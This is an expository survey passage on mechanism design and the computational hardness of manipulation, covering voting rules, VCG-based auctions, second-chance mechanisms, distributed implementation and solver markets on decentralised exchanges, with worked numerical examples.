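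Randomisation doesn't help the truthful designer in the team example. Suppose the centre gives a manager with no favourite an independent set with probability *α*. A manager who names an independent set as her favourite then can't get it with a probability higher than *α*, because otherwise the manager with no favourite would name it too. Lowering *α* from 1 to 0.9 raises the expected total by 0.1 if the manager has no favourite. But it lowers the total by 0.2 for each type whose favourite is an independent set, because the best substitute is a team with friends in it, worth 2 instead of 4. At least one such type exists whenever there is an independent set to find, and every type is equally likely, so the centre does best with *α* = 1. It still has to find an independent set, so the theorem remains true for this example if the centre may use lotteries.

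### How often is the problem hard?

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and Conitzer acknowledges that this kind of hardness may not prevent manipulation in every case. Suppose none of the 40 employees has more than three friends. The manager can choose anyone, cross out that person's friends, and repeat. Each choice removes at most four people, so she can always choose ten and find the profitable lie by hand. Even in a harder network of this size, a computer could check all 848 million teams of ten in minutes.

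Larger companies can make the manager's search much harder, but they also make her failure less likely to raise welfare. Failure raises welfare only when she has no favourite, which has probability 1/(*N* + 1). That is about one in 848 million for teams of 10 from 40, and about one in 4.5 × 10^47 for teams of 50 from 200.

Under the truthful mechanism, the centre has to search just as rarely, because it does so only when the manager reports no favourite. This happens with probability 1/(*N* + 1), so even if the centre then checks all *N* teams, it checks fewer than one team per run on average. The theorem is still correct, since the problem is NP-complete for a centre that must be ready for any report. But a centre whose managers are drawn from this distribution would almost never face the hard case.

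### Can a different distribution make the gain larger?

A designer might try to rescue the example by raising the probability that the manager has no favourite. Let *q* be that probability, *p* the probability that any given team is her favourite, and *I* the number of teams that are independent sets.

If the centre ever picks an independent set, whatever the report that leads to it, a manager with no favourite can make that report. A truthful mechanism must then give her an independent set anyway, and the best such mechanism grants every favourite. The alternative is never to pick an independent set, as in the last column of the table. This gains 1 whenever the manager has no favourite, which adds *q* to expected welfare. It loses 2 whenever her favourite is an independent set, which subtracts 2*pI*. So the optimal truthful mechanism requires a search only if

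*q* < 2*pI*.

When all types are equally likely, the condition holds as long as there is at least one independent set. In the example with four employees, *I* is 3, so *q* must be less than 6*p*, which means less than one half. If *q* is 0.6 instead, the best truthful mechanism never picks an independent set, and its expected welfare is 2.6. The non-truthful mechanism gives 3.0 if the manager fails to find the lie, but only 2.4 if she finds it, so it is no longer true that nothing is lost if she succeeds.

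The inequality also limits how hard her problem can be. If the designer wants *q* to be 0.1, the favourites have a total probability of 0.9, and the independent sets among them must have a total probability of more than 0.05. More than one team in 18 must therefore be an independent set, so either the manager or the centre could find one by trying teams at random, in fewer than 18 attempts on average.

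Raising the stakes doesn't get round this. Let the manager's favourite be worth *M* to her instead of 3. The condition becomes *q* < (*M* − 1)*pI*, so with a large enough *M*, *q* can be large even if independent sets are rare. But total welfare rises with *M* too. The expected gain if the manager always fails is still *q*, while expected welfare under the truthful mechanism is at least *Np*(*M* + 1). As a share of welfare, the gain is therefore less than

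(*M* − 1)*pI* / *Np*(*M* + 1),

which is less than *I*/*N*, the chance that a team picked at random is an independent set. Changing the other utilities leaves the bound as it is. If some favourites are more likely than others, it holds with a team drawn from the distribution of favourites.

The designer can gain as much as a thousandth of total welfare from the manager's failure only if random guessing would find the lie in fewer than a thousand attempts on average. If only one team in a billion is an independent set, random guessing is hopeless without a computer, but the designer gains less than a billionth of total welfare.

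## Can a designer count on gaining when agents fail?

In the team example, the company gains when the manager has no favourite and can't find her profitable lie. Othman and Sandholm asked how widely a designer can arrange such gains. They call a mechanism manipulation-optimal if it meets two conditions. When every agent plays its best strategy, the designer does as well as with an optimal truthful mechanism. When any agent who would gain by lying does anything other than tell its best lie, the designer does strictly better. The second condition covers every possible mistake, so a designer using such a mechanism wouldn't need to predict which ones agents make.

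### Two types that gain from lying

The first-price auction fails the second condition. Suppose Ann and Ben each bid half their value in equilibrium, and Ben's value is 0.7, so he bids 0.35. Ann should bid 0.4 if her value is 0.8 and 0.3 if it is 0.6. If her value is 0.6 and she mistakenly bids 0.4, the seller receives 0.4 instead of 0.35. But if her value is 0.8 and she mistakenly bids 0.3, the seller receives 0.35 instead of 0.4. Each mistake replaces one of these two revenues with the other, so the seller can't gain from both.

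Othman and Sandholm prove that the same conflict arises whenever one agent has two types that gain from lying and whose best lies lead to different outcomes. The designer's objective is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, where weights may be zero, and may also include a separate value for the outcome itself. This covers both social welfare and revenue.

Take an agent with weight *γ* and hold the other agents' reports fixed. Type *a*'s best lie leads to outcome *A*, and type *b*'s best lie leads to outcome *B*. Let *D*(*A*) and *D*(*B*) be what these outcomes are worth to the designer apart from this agent's own utility. If type *b* mistakenly tells type *a*'s lie, the outcome is *A* instead of *B*, and the designer has to gain:

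*γu*ᵇ(*B*) + *D*(*B*) < *γu*ᵇ(*A*) + *D*(*A*).

Type *b* likes *B* at least as much as *A*, because *B* comes from its best lie. The agent's own utility therefore can't be the source of the designer's gain, so *D*(*B*) < *D*(*A*). If type *a* mistakenly tells type *b*'s lie, the designer again has to gain:

*γu*ᵃ(*A*) + *D*(*A*) < *γu*ᵃ(*B*) + *D*(*B*).

Type *a* likes *A* at least as much as *B*, so *D*(*A*) < *D*(*B*), which contradicts the previous result. This contradiction does not arise with the manager because she gains from lying only when she has no favourite team.

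The contradiction disappears if the designer only has to do no worse after a mistake. The same steps then give *D*(*A*) = *D*(*B*), and if the agent has any weight, each type must also be indifferent between *A* and *B*. Mixing up the two lies then makes no difference to the designer, though other mistakes might still help. Othman and Sandholm keep the strict condition because they want mechanisms that benefit from mistakes, not ones that are unaffected by them.

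The strict condition also covers mistakes that people may never make. For example, a seller who knew that bidders err only by bidding too much would never lose from their errors in a first-price auction. Othman and Sandholm suggest that a designer with probabilities for agents' types, and perhaps for their behaviour, could look for good non-truthful mechanisms directly. The designer would then have to predict mistakes, which the strict condition does not require.

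### One type that gains from lying

Restricting each agent to one such type isn't always enough. If the designer cares only about one agent's utility, that agent's mistakes can't help, because they never raise that utility. The company can gain from the manager's failure because it also counts the director's utility.

With two agents who both report, a designer who maximises social welfare can gain. Othman and Sandholm give an example that works as follows. Rosa and Carl are each of type L or H, and their reports lead to one of four outcomes:

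| Rosa reports | Carl reports | Rosa's utility if L | Rosa's utility if H | Carl's utility if L | Carl's utility if H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| H | L | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| L | H | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| L | L | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting H is a dominant strategy for both Rosa and Carl, whatever their types. If both are L and play well, they lie and their utilities total 2. If one or both tell the truth by mistake, the total is 3 or 4. If only Rosa is L, her mistake raises the total from 5 to 6, and if only Carl is L, his raises it from 4 to 5.

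The truthful version of this mechanism always chooses the outcome in the top row. A truthful mechanism that improves on it must still choose that outcome when both are H, because its total of 7 is the highest available. If only Rosa is L, the only better outcome gives her 0, and she would claim to be H to get 1. The same goes for Carl. If both are L, every other outcome gives one of them 0, and that person would claim to be H.

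The last step fails if the centre can toss a coin. When both report L, it can choose between the two middle rows with equal probability. Rosa then expects 2 and Carl 1.5, so neither gains by claiming to be H, which would give them 1. Neither gains by claiming to be L when they are H, because Rosa would expect 2.5 instead of 3, and Carl 3 instead of 4. This truthful mechanism yields 3.5 when both are L, so the example is manipulation-optimal only if the designer can't use lotteries.

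Many auctions and elections treat all participants alike. Othman and Sandholm prove that if the agents also have the same possible utilities and the designer maximises social welfare, no mechanism with dominant strategies is manipulation-optimal. Suppose L is the type that gains from lying and H is its best lie. For the mechanism to be manipulation-optimal, welfare must rise when everyone is L and mistakenly tells the truth. Because the agents are alike, each must prefer this outcome to the one they get when everyone lies, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Then a truthful mechanism can choose the better outcome when everyone reports L and keep the outcome from when everyone lies in all other cases. No agent of type L would spoil the better outcome by claiming to be H. If type H also prefers the better outcome, the truthful mechanism can choose it for any combination of L and H. Either way, the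 original mechanism was not as good as the best truthful one.

### Hardness as a shield in elections

Othman and Sandholm consider their results less discouraging for elections, where designers have no good truthful rule to give up. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that if at least three candidates can win and no single voter dictates the result, some voter can sometimes gain by misstating their preferences. For example, a voter who prefers Nader to Gore and Gore to Bush may do better by voting for Gore if Nader has no chance of winning.

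In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed using rules that make such lies hard to compute. They constructed a rule for which computing one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote.

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* that adding a preround can make many common voting rules hard to manipulate. In the preround, the centre pairs off the candidates and keeps the one in each pair whom more voters prefer. It then applies the original rule to the remaining candidates. If the centre announces the pairs before the vote, manipulation becomes NP-hard even for a voter who knows everyone else's ballot.

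Suppose 30 preround pairs are tied before the last voter votes. Her ballot breaks each tie separately, so she can choose among 2^30, or about a billion, sets of survivors. The other ballots can make her favourite's victory depend on a list of conditions, such as "at least one of these three candidates survives". Suppose there are ten conditions, the survivors face a plurality vote, and her favourite has 42 votes. Each condition has its own rival with 40 votes. For each condition, four more voters prefer its three candidates but rank that rival next. If all three drop out, the rival gets those four votes and beats her favourite 44 to 42. She therefore has to find a set of survivors that satisfies every condition. This is the satisfiability problem, a standard NP-complete problem.

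If the centre draws the pairs at random after the vote, the voter has to work out which ballot gives her favourite the best chance, which is as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. If the centre alternates between drawing pairs and collecting parts of the ballots, she needs a plan for every possible draw. Finding that plan belongs to a class of problems that researchers presume to be harder still.

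These results depend on a large number of candidates. With five candidates, a voter can try all 120 possible ballots. But a group whose members have votes of different weights can face a hard problem even with three candidates. Conitzer proves this for the single transferable vote and for every rule that awards points by position, except plurality. Suppose 59 voters rank the candidates B, P, A, another 40 rank them A, B, P, and 40 more rank them P, A, B. A group of shareholders with 40 votes wants P to win. To get B eliminated first, they need to bring A and P above 59 first places each, so they must split their votes into two blocks of exactly 20. Deciding whether a set of numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums is NP-complete, but it is hard only when the numbers are enormous, and a computer can solve it at once for 40 votes.

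### Why manipulation is usually easy

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, but a voting rule protects elections well only if most manipulable elections are hard to manipulate. *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) gives a simple method that works on most manipulable elections. The manipulators first work out which candidate, X, would win if they cast arbitrary ballots. Then, for each other candidate Y, they work out who would win if they all ranked Y first and X last. With five candidates, this takes five counts.

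The method always succeeds if an election meets two conditions. The manipulators must be able to make exactly two candidates win, X and Y, and if any of their possible ballots would elect Y, then ranking Y first and X last must elect Y too. A rule can therefore be usually hard to manipulate only if most manipulable elections violate one of these conditions. Conitzer and Sandholm think this is unlikely for any sensible rule, because higher rankings ought to help a candidate and three candidates are rarely almost level in a large electorate. In simulations with three candidates and one manipulator, when voters tended to agree a little and there were enough of them, both conditions held in almost all manipulable elections under every common rule. With random ballots, the share still rose above 70 per cent for every rule.

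A designer can avoid the result by using randomness. One rule picks two candidates at random and elects the one the majority prefers. Voters then always do best by voting honestly, but with five candidates, someone who would beat every rival wins only two times in five.

Other theorems assume less about the rule but more about the voters, since they take every ballot to be equally likely. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, consider a voter who replaces their ballot with a random one. If the rule is not close to a dictatorship and each of the three candidates wins reasonably often, the probability that this helps the voter, summed over all voters, is at least a fixed positive amount, however large the electorate. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended this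 to four or more candidates for rules that treat all candidates alike, with a manipulator who shuffles four neighbouring candidates on a ballot. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, showed that the rule need not treat candidates alike.

Mossel and Rácz prove that the share of elections some voter can manipulate is at least

*ε*^15 / (10^39 *n*^67 *k*^166),

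where *n* is the number of voters, *k* is the number of candidates, and *ε* is the share of results one would have to change to make the rule impossible to manipulate. For 100 voters, four candidates and *ε* = 0.1, this is about 10^−288. They didn't try to find the best possible bound, and the true share may be far larger. The theorem excludes rules under which the share shrinks exponentially, but it doesn't establish that any particular election is easy to manipulate. Friedgut and colleagues also note that real ballots are far from uniformly random, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a profitable lie easily.

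### Lies that are hard to notice

Some designers rely on lies being hard for agents to notice instead of hard to compute. In 2020, Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill defined a lie as obvious if its best possible result is better than honesty's best, or its worst possible result is better than honesty's worst. They proved that, under some conditions, these are the lies that even agents with limited reasoning can recognise. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) restates this result. In a first-price auction, bidding below one's value is an obvious lie, because an honest bid can never earn a profit.

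In a plurality election with many voters, no lie counts as obvious. If a voter is honest, the best possible result is that their favourite wins and the worst is that their least favourite wins. No other ballot improves either result. Yet a Nader supporter who has seen an opinion poll can easily see why they should vote for Gore. A lie can be easy to find without being obvious because the definition leaves out what agents know about each other.

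*Willy Wonka Mechanisms* (2024) cites evidence from school admissions to motivate designing mechanisms that rule out only obvious lies. The 2025 paper on multi-object allocation describes which fair and efficient ways of allocating identical objects rule out obvious lies. *Non-obvious Manipulability in the Additively Separable Group Activity Selection Problem* (2026) looks for efficient mechanisms of this kind for assigning people to group activities. A centre can compute an efficient outcome only from the values that agents report, so an agent who finds a less obvious lie can still reduce welfare.

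### Questionnaires that catch liars

*Complex Questionnaires* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2014) shows how an official who decides on applications but cannot check applicants' claims can exploit the limits of liars' reasoning. Suppose a university wants to accept scholars who are interested in at least two of law, economics and history. If it asks about each field, a liar who studies what accepted answers have in common will notice that every accepted applicant who says no to one question says yes to the other two. Anyone who follows this pattern always passes.

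Suppose the university asks instead about three books, one on law and economics, one on law and history, and one on economic history. A scholar knows a book only if they are interested in both of its fields, so accepted scholars know either one book or all three. Among the accepted forms, one answer never determines another. A liar who can detect only links between two answers must therefore guess among eight possible forms, four of which pass, giving a one in two chance of success. A form with seven questions lowers the chance to one in three, the lowest possible here. If there are many acceptable profiles, the university can reduce the chance almost to zero and still decide correctly about every honest applicant.

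Better reasoners can defeat these forms. A liar who notices how two answers determine the third passes the book test every time. Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that liars can't copy a whole accepted form or work out which fields the books represent. In their *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, liars are limited in a different way, because they start from their true profile when constructing a false one.

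Many types of applicant gain from lying here, but their best lies all lead to acceptance, so Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result doesn't apply. The designer can still lose if the liars succeed. Everyone wants to be accepted, so if everyone is willing to lie, a truthful mechanism must give every applicant the same chance. The best truthful mechanism accepts either everyone or no one, whichever the official prefers. A questionnaire that every liar can pass accepts everyone, so the official loses only if they would rather accept no one, as a visa office might.

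### Gaining from confusion

In *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, Li and Dworczak (2024) ask whether a designer should avoid mechanisms that confuse agents. They call a mechanism simple if every agent can recognise one strategy as best. If agents can rule out only obviously dominated strategies, the simple mechanisms are the obviously strategy-proof ones. In some cases the designer does better with a confusing mechanism than with the best simple one, whatever the confused agents do.

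In one example, a platform earns a fee of 1/3 from the buyer whenever two traders, Amy and Bo, exchange one unit of an asset. Either can be the seller. Amy values the asset at 0 or 2/3, and Bo values it at 1/3 or 1. Both values are low with probability 2/5, both are high with probability 2/5, and each mixed case has probability 1/10. In the best simple mechanism, the platform asks Amy whether she will sell at 0. If she refuses, it asks Bo whether he will sell at 1/3. Both refuse only when both values are high, so trade occurs with probability 3/5 and the platform earns 1/5 on average.

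Suppose the platform then asks Amy whether she will sell at 2/3. If both values are high, she accepts, and Bo pays 1 including the fee. But if Amy values the asset at 0, her first choice is no longer obvious. If she refuses to sell at 0, she may get to sell at 2/3 later, or she may have to pay 2/3, including the fee, for an asset that is worthless to her. A trade takes place whatever she does, so the platform always earns 1/3.

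When Amy's value is 0, Bo's value is low four times in five, so refusing the first offer by mistake lowers her average payoff by 0.4. The platform earns no more from this mistake than it would if she played well. It gains because it no longer requires her best choice to be obvious. A truthful direct mechanism could also earn 1/3 if honesty only had to be best on average.

More generally, Li and Dworczak show that making a mechanism simple for every type can rule out good outcomes for some types. The designer may then do better by letting an unlikely type be confused. Zhou (2025) considers a related problem, in which the designer has probabilities for only part of the agents' private information. Asking about the rest can help, but Zhou gives conditions under which a designer who wants a guaranteed result should ignore it.

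Li and Dworczak prove that, in the sale of a single item, no confusing mechanism is certain to earn more than the best rising-price clock auction. But a seller may gain by letting bidders jump to a price above the clock. Jumping is a mistake, but a bidder who can't compare strategies case by case can't rule it out. If nobody jumps, the seller earns the same as in the auction without jumps, and if somebody does, expected revenue rises. With a single buyer and a posted price, the seller generally has no such opportunity, because any confusing alternative that could earn more could also earn less.

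## Can agents be given the search and still want to do it well?

In the team example, the company gains when the manager fails to find her lie. VCG payments can instead give the designer and the agent who does the computing the same goal, because they tie each agent's profit to total welfare. An agent who knows of a better allocation than the centre's then has a reason to propose it. This helps a centre that can't find the best allocation by itself, as in large combinatorial auctions.

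### When the centre takes a shortcut

In the airport auction, airline X values the pair of slots at 10, Y values the landing slot at 7, and Z values the take-off slot at 6. VCG sells the slots to Y and Z because their values add up to 13. Suppose the centre saves time by accepting the highest bid, then the next highest bid it can still satisfy, and so on. It still charges each airline the loss it causes the others, but uses the same shortcut to calculate that loss.

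If everyone is honest, the shortcut accepts X's bid and has nothing left to sell, so the total is 10. Without X, the others would have had a total of 13, so X pays 13 for a pair it values at 10. X would do better by bidding 5. Y can also gain by lying. If it bids 11, the shortcut accepts Y and then Z, and Y pays 10 − 6 = 4 for a slot it values at 7. But if Z's value were only 1, the same lie would make Y pay 9, and the total would fall from 10 to 8. Y's best bid depends on Z's, so Y has no dominant strategy.

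Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, call a mechanism VCG-based if it applies VCG payments to the output of an algorithm that need not find the best outcome. As in VCG, an agent does best when the sum of its true value and the others' reported values is as large as possible. If the algorithm misses the best outcome, an agent may be able to raise this sum by misreporting its value, and that is its only reason to lie.

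Such lies can still do harm, because agents have to guess what the others will report. Nisan and Ronen's example is a single-item auction whose algorithm wrongly picks the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would therefore like to bid just below Bob, and Bob would then like to bid just below Alice, so Carol may end up winning even though she values the item least.

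### How few shortcuts keep VCG truthful

A shortcut keeps the auction truthful if the centre decides in advance which allocations to consider and always chooses the best of those. For example, it could sell all the items as one lot to the highest bidder. Nisan and Ronen prove that, apart from cases involving exact ties, a VCG-based combinatorial auction is truthful only if it works this way. The airport's shortcut doesn't, because it sells to Y and Z when X bids 5 but not when X bids 10, even though that would still be the best allocation.

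The proof changes the agents' reports one at a time. Suppose a truthful mechanism picks allocation *x* for types *v*, although *y*, which it picks for some other reports *w*, would be better. Let *z* be the same as *v*, except that each agent puts an enormous value on what it gets in *y*.

1. Start from *w* and switch the agents to *z* one by one. The outcome has to stay *y*. If it changed at some switch, the agent who switched would gain by lying, either before the switch or after it.
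2. Now switch them one by one from *z* to *v*. At each step *y* is still the best allocation the algorithm ever picks, and the agent who switches could secure it by repeating its old report. A truthful mechanism must therefore still pick *y*.
3. After the last switch, the types are *v* and the outcome is *y*, which contradicts the assumption that it was *x*.

A truthful VCG-based auction that isn't optimal therefore has some allocation that it never picks. Suppose each agent wants only the bundle it would get in that allocation. Then some agent goes without an item that no one else wants. When the airport sells both slots as one lot and X stays away, Y gets both, and the take-off slot goes unused although Z would have paid for it.

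The result is harsher when a buyer wants the cheapest set of links that carries a broadcast across a network. A truthful VCG-based mechanism either always finds the cheapest set or sometimes picks one whose cost exceeds the minimum by an arbitrarily large amount. If it ever misses the cheapest set, the owners of the links outside that set can raise their costs without making it switch to it.

These theorems cover VCG payments and their weighted variants, and the proofs need values or costs that can be arbitrarily large. Nisan and Ronen leave open whether similar results hold for bounded values or randomised algorithms. Other kinds of truthful mechanism exist for some auctions, but the theorems do not cover how much welfare they can guarantee.

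### A second chance

Nisan and Ronen's remedy is to let an agent test a lie instead of telling it. Their second-chance mechanism has four steps:

1. The centre publishes its algorithm and a time limit.
2. Each agent reports its valuation and also submits an appeal. This is a program that reads everybody's reports and returns a different set of reports for the algorithm to try.
3. The centre runs its algorithm on the original reports and on the output of every appeal. It values all the resulting allocations by the original reports and keeps the best.
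4. The agents pay according to the VCG formula, applied to the allocation that the centre kept.

At the airport, Y can report its true value of 7 and submit the appeal "raise my bid to 11". The original reports lead to an allocation worth 10. If Z's value is 6, the appeal leads to an allocation worth 7 + 6 = 13, so the centre chooses that one. If Z's value is 1, the appeal leads to an allocation worth only 7 + 1 = 8, so the centre ignores it. Y no longer has to guess Z's bid, because the centre follows the appeal only when it leads to a better allocation.

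The centre must also make sure that an honest X doesn't pay 13 for a pair worth 10. In a variant of the mechanism, it runs the algorithm once more for each agent, with that agent's reported values set to zero, and considers these allocations too. An honest agent then never loses money. In the example, the run that leaves out X finds the allocation worth 13, even without an appeal.

The agents suggest where the algorithm goes wrong, and the centre tests their suggestions. With *n* agents, the basic mechanism takes about *n* + 1 runs of the algorithm, plus the time for the appeals. If everyone is honest, the result is at least as good as the algorithm's own.

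### What "feasibly dominant" promises

Honesty is not a dominant strategy in the second-chance mechanism. Honest reports form an ex post equilibrium only if the mechanism always finds the best allocation the algorithm can produce, which is presumably as hard as solving the original problem. Nisan and Ronen therefore use a weaker standard. An action is feasibly dominant for an agent if, when choosing it, the agent knows of no situation in which another action would do better. They compare this to entering a program in a chess match. No one can compute the best program, but a player can still be satisfied with one if they know of no opponent against whom another would do better.

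They prove that an honest, feasibly dominant action exists for any agent that has studied only the centre's algorithm and not the other agents' appeals. Instead of lying, the agent can write an appeal that works out the lie it would have told, tries it, and returns either the lie or the truth, whichever gives the better result. The centre then considers every allocation the lie could have produced and values it using the agent's true report. The appeal's time limit must be a constant multiple of the time the agent would have needed to work out its lie.

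An agent that knows something about the others' appeals may have reason to lie, because a false report could make those appeals work better. Nisan and Ronen extend the theorem to agents who consider a limited family of such appeals, but the time limit may then have to be squared. If the agent's effort grows like *n*², for example, the limit may have to grow like *n*⁴.

The standard also depends on what agents know. For an agent that can't think of any alternative, every action is feasibly dominant, including a foolish lie. The theorem gives informed agents a reason to be honest, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will find a good appeal.

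Nisan and Ronen wrote that nobody had tested the method. They pointed to 1989 experiments by Jeffrey Banks, John Ledyard and David Porter, which let bidders improve on a provisional allocation and were relatively successful. In a later auction by Paul Brewer, bidders who found a better allocation received a share of the extra revenue. *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Parkes and Shneidman, 2004) reports that this led human bidders to make a real effort.

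### Agents who run the algorithm

Parkes and Shneidman want the agents to run the optimisation algorithm as well, while the centre still collects the reports and enforces the outcome. They call a design faithful if following the prescribed algorithm is an ex post equilibrium.

Simply dividing the work of VCG among the agents is not faithful. At the airport, Y pays 4 because the others would get 10 without it but get 6 with it. If Y helps to find the best allocation without Y, it can suppress the allocation that gives X the pair and pay nothing. Y wants the main problem solved well, since its profit rises with the total, and would sabotage only the calculation of its own charge.

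If the charge leaves out what the others could have had, this motive disappears. The centre then pays each airline the others' total value, which is 13 for X, 6 for Y and 7 for Z. That is 26 in all, for an allocation worth 13. Parkes and Shneidman offer three ways of keeping the ordinary VCG charges:

- **Partition.** No agent works on its own charge. X and Z find the best allocation without Y, and all three work on the main problem.
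- **Information revelation.** Agents only answer questions about their own preferences, such as which bundle they would buy at given prices, and the centre checks that the answers are consistent. Some rising-price combinatorial auctions work in this way.
- **Redundancy.** The centre gives each piece of work to two agents. If their answers differ, it does the calculation itself and punishes whoever was wrong.

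Partition removes an agent's reason to cheat but doesn't motivate it to do the work. Neither X nor Z gains or loses from Y's charge, and Parkes and Shneidman assume that indifferent agents do as the designer asks. If the calculation takes any effort, X and Z will want to skip it. Parkes and Shneidman admit that their model treats computation as effortless, even though sharing it is worthwhile only when it is burdensome. Redundancy helps, because an agent who skips the work risks a fine. But two agents who hand in the same wrong answer won't trigger a check, so the centre also needs to make occasional random checks.

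Sharing the computation among agents doesn't enlarge the set of social choice functions that a designer can achieve. Parkes and Shneidman note that, by the revelation principle, any function with a faithful design also has a direct mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy. The benefit is that agents do computing that the centre would otherwise have to do.

Later designs rely less on a centre. *A Distributed Platform for Mechanism Design* (2008) describes an implementation of VCG whose only central authority is a bank that computes the payments. In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025), agents exchange messages only with their neighbours. An agent's incentive to follow the algorithm usually still depends on the others following it. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) gives an example with VCG-like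 taxes in which two players must agree on a number. One prefers 1 and the other prefers 2. The first player can sometimes gain by departing from the algorithm, so following it is not a dominant strategy.

### Leaving the decision to whoever knows the cost

A centre can hand over a decision instead of a calculation. *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints* (Mookherjee and Tsumagari, 2012) studies a buyer with two suppliers who privately know their unit costs and can send only a limited number of bits. Costs can take any value in a range, so some suppliers with different costs have to send the same messages. If the buyer sets the quantities, these suppliers all produce the same amount. If the buyer instead announces a payment for each quantity and lets the suppliers choose, each can adjust its output to its own cost.

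Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer values successive units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The only supplier has a cost per unit of 3 or 7, with equal chances, and can't send any messages. If the buyer has to fix the quantity, it orders three units, because the average cost is 5. The units are worth 24 and cost 15 on average, for an average gain of 9. If the buyer instead offers to pay 10 for the first unit, 8 for the second and so on, less a fixed fee of 4, the supplier makes four units when its cost is 3 and two when its cost is 7. The gain is 28 − 12 = 16 in the first case and 18 − 14 = 4 in the second, or 10 on average.

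With unlimited messages, the supplier could report its cost and the buyer could order four units or two, as one would expect from the revelation principle. Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove that, with limited messages, any mechanism in which the buyer sets the quantities is strictly worse than some mechanism in which the suppliers set them.

The theorem holds because the buyer has to leave the suppliers some profit whether or not they have this freedom, since only they know their costs. The buyer can allow for this by treating each unit as more expensive than it is. For example, if a supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a buyer who cares only about its own profit should count a cost of 0.3 as 0.6. After this adjustment, the need for honesty imposes no further restriction, and the only remaining limit is on what the parties can tell each other.

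The proof assumes that the suppliers can choose their quantities independently, that their costs are independent, and that the buyer's first units are extremely valuable. The equilibrium is Bayesian. The theorem doesn't cover the sale of a single painting, because two buyers can't independently decide to take it. It also leaves out the effort of writing and reading the contracts, which may need a separate payment schedule for every possible exchange of messages.

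### Paying outsiders to compute

A centre can also buy the answer from outsiders with no stake in the outcome. This works best when answers are hard to find but easy to check. *V3rified* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2024) studies a client on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, who offers a reward of 1 for such an answer. The client wants a quick answer but also wants several providers to take part, so that it doesn't depend on one. Providers with higher costs are faster.

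The client can announce how it will divide the reward among providers based on when they submit answers. Or it can hold a truthful auction, in which providers first report their costs and times. Suppose the reward is 1 and five providers have costs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The reward could cover the costs of at most four of them. If the client divides it equally, only the three cheapest take part, and each gets 1/3. If a fourth joined, each would get 1/4, which wouldn't cover the fourth's cost of 0.4.

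Dividing the reward equally always attracts at least half of the largest number of providers the client could afford. No other reward rule or truthful auction can guarantee a larger share in every case. Paying faster providers more, in the proportions 1/*m*, 1/(*m* + 1), 1/(*m* + 2) and so on, guarantees a share that approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, as the affordable number grows. The proven guarantee for this rule exceeds one half only when the client could afford more than 60 providers.

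The truthful auction does better on speed. In the example, equal division leaves out the two fastest providers, while the auction by Gong and colleagues can choose the providers with costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. It pays the first two the next-higher reported cost, 0.2 and 0.3, and gives the remaining 0.5 to the third, which is the fastest. No reward rule can guarantee both speed and a reasonable number of participants, because a fast provider may need almost the whole reward, and submission times don't show how much it needs. If each range of times corresponds to a known cost, a reward rule can do as well as if nobody were strategic.

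A mechanism can therefore hand over the computation and still ask for honest reports, and here the truthful mechanism has the advantage. But if one provider reports being both slower and more expensive than another, the auction cancels the job, so a malicious provider could block it. In simulations with up to 1,000 providers and randomly drawn costs, both reward rules attracted more providers than their worst-case guarantees, and the auction produced faster first answers. The model assumes that providers can't copy each other's answers and don't collude.

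### Solver competitions in currency trading

Outsiders already compete to compute trades on decentralised exchanges, which are markets that run on blockchains. The simplest way to trade there is to swap one currency for another in a pool, where a formula sets a price that gets worse as the trade gets larger. A large trade may therefore do better if the trader splits it among several pools or finds a dealer who holds the currency. On CoWSwap, 1inch Fusion and UniswapX, outside firms called solvers search for such routes and compete to fill orders, which CoWSwap groups into batches. A solver that finds a better route can offer a better price and still make a profit.

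In *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025) compared trades on these platforms between August 2023 and February 2024 with what a single Uniswap pool would have paid at the same moment, after fees. For trades between ether and a dollar-based currency, all three platforms beat the older type of pool, and by at least 1 per cent on trades above 100 ether. Against the newer type, the typical gain was close to zero or slightly negative, and only CoWSwap was consistently better. It gained more than 0.2 per cent on the largest trades, while the other two gained 0.1 per cent or less. For PEPE, a much less widely traded currency, solvers clearly beat the newer pools but barely beat the older ones, which held most of the PEPE on offer.

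The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because Yuminaga and colleagues used a single pool as their benchmark, and ordinary routing software can also split a trade among pools. They also cite a finding that CoWSwap's batches rarely contain orders that can fill each other, although matching such orders is one of the main attractions of batching.

A few firms do most of the solving. Between August 2023 and February 2025, the largest solver on CoWSwap had about 25 per cent of the volume, and the next five had about 10 per cent each. On 1inch Fusion the top three had 80 per cent, and on UniswapX two firms had more than 90 per cent. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (2024) offers an explanation. In its model, entering the auction and searching for a good price are both costly, and solvers' searches can interfere with each other. These costs can keep out all but a small fraction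 of potential solvers and leave the trader with a worse price.

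## How hard is it for agents to play a non-truthful mechanism well?

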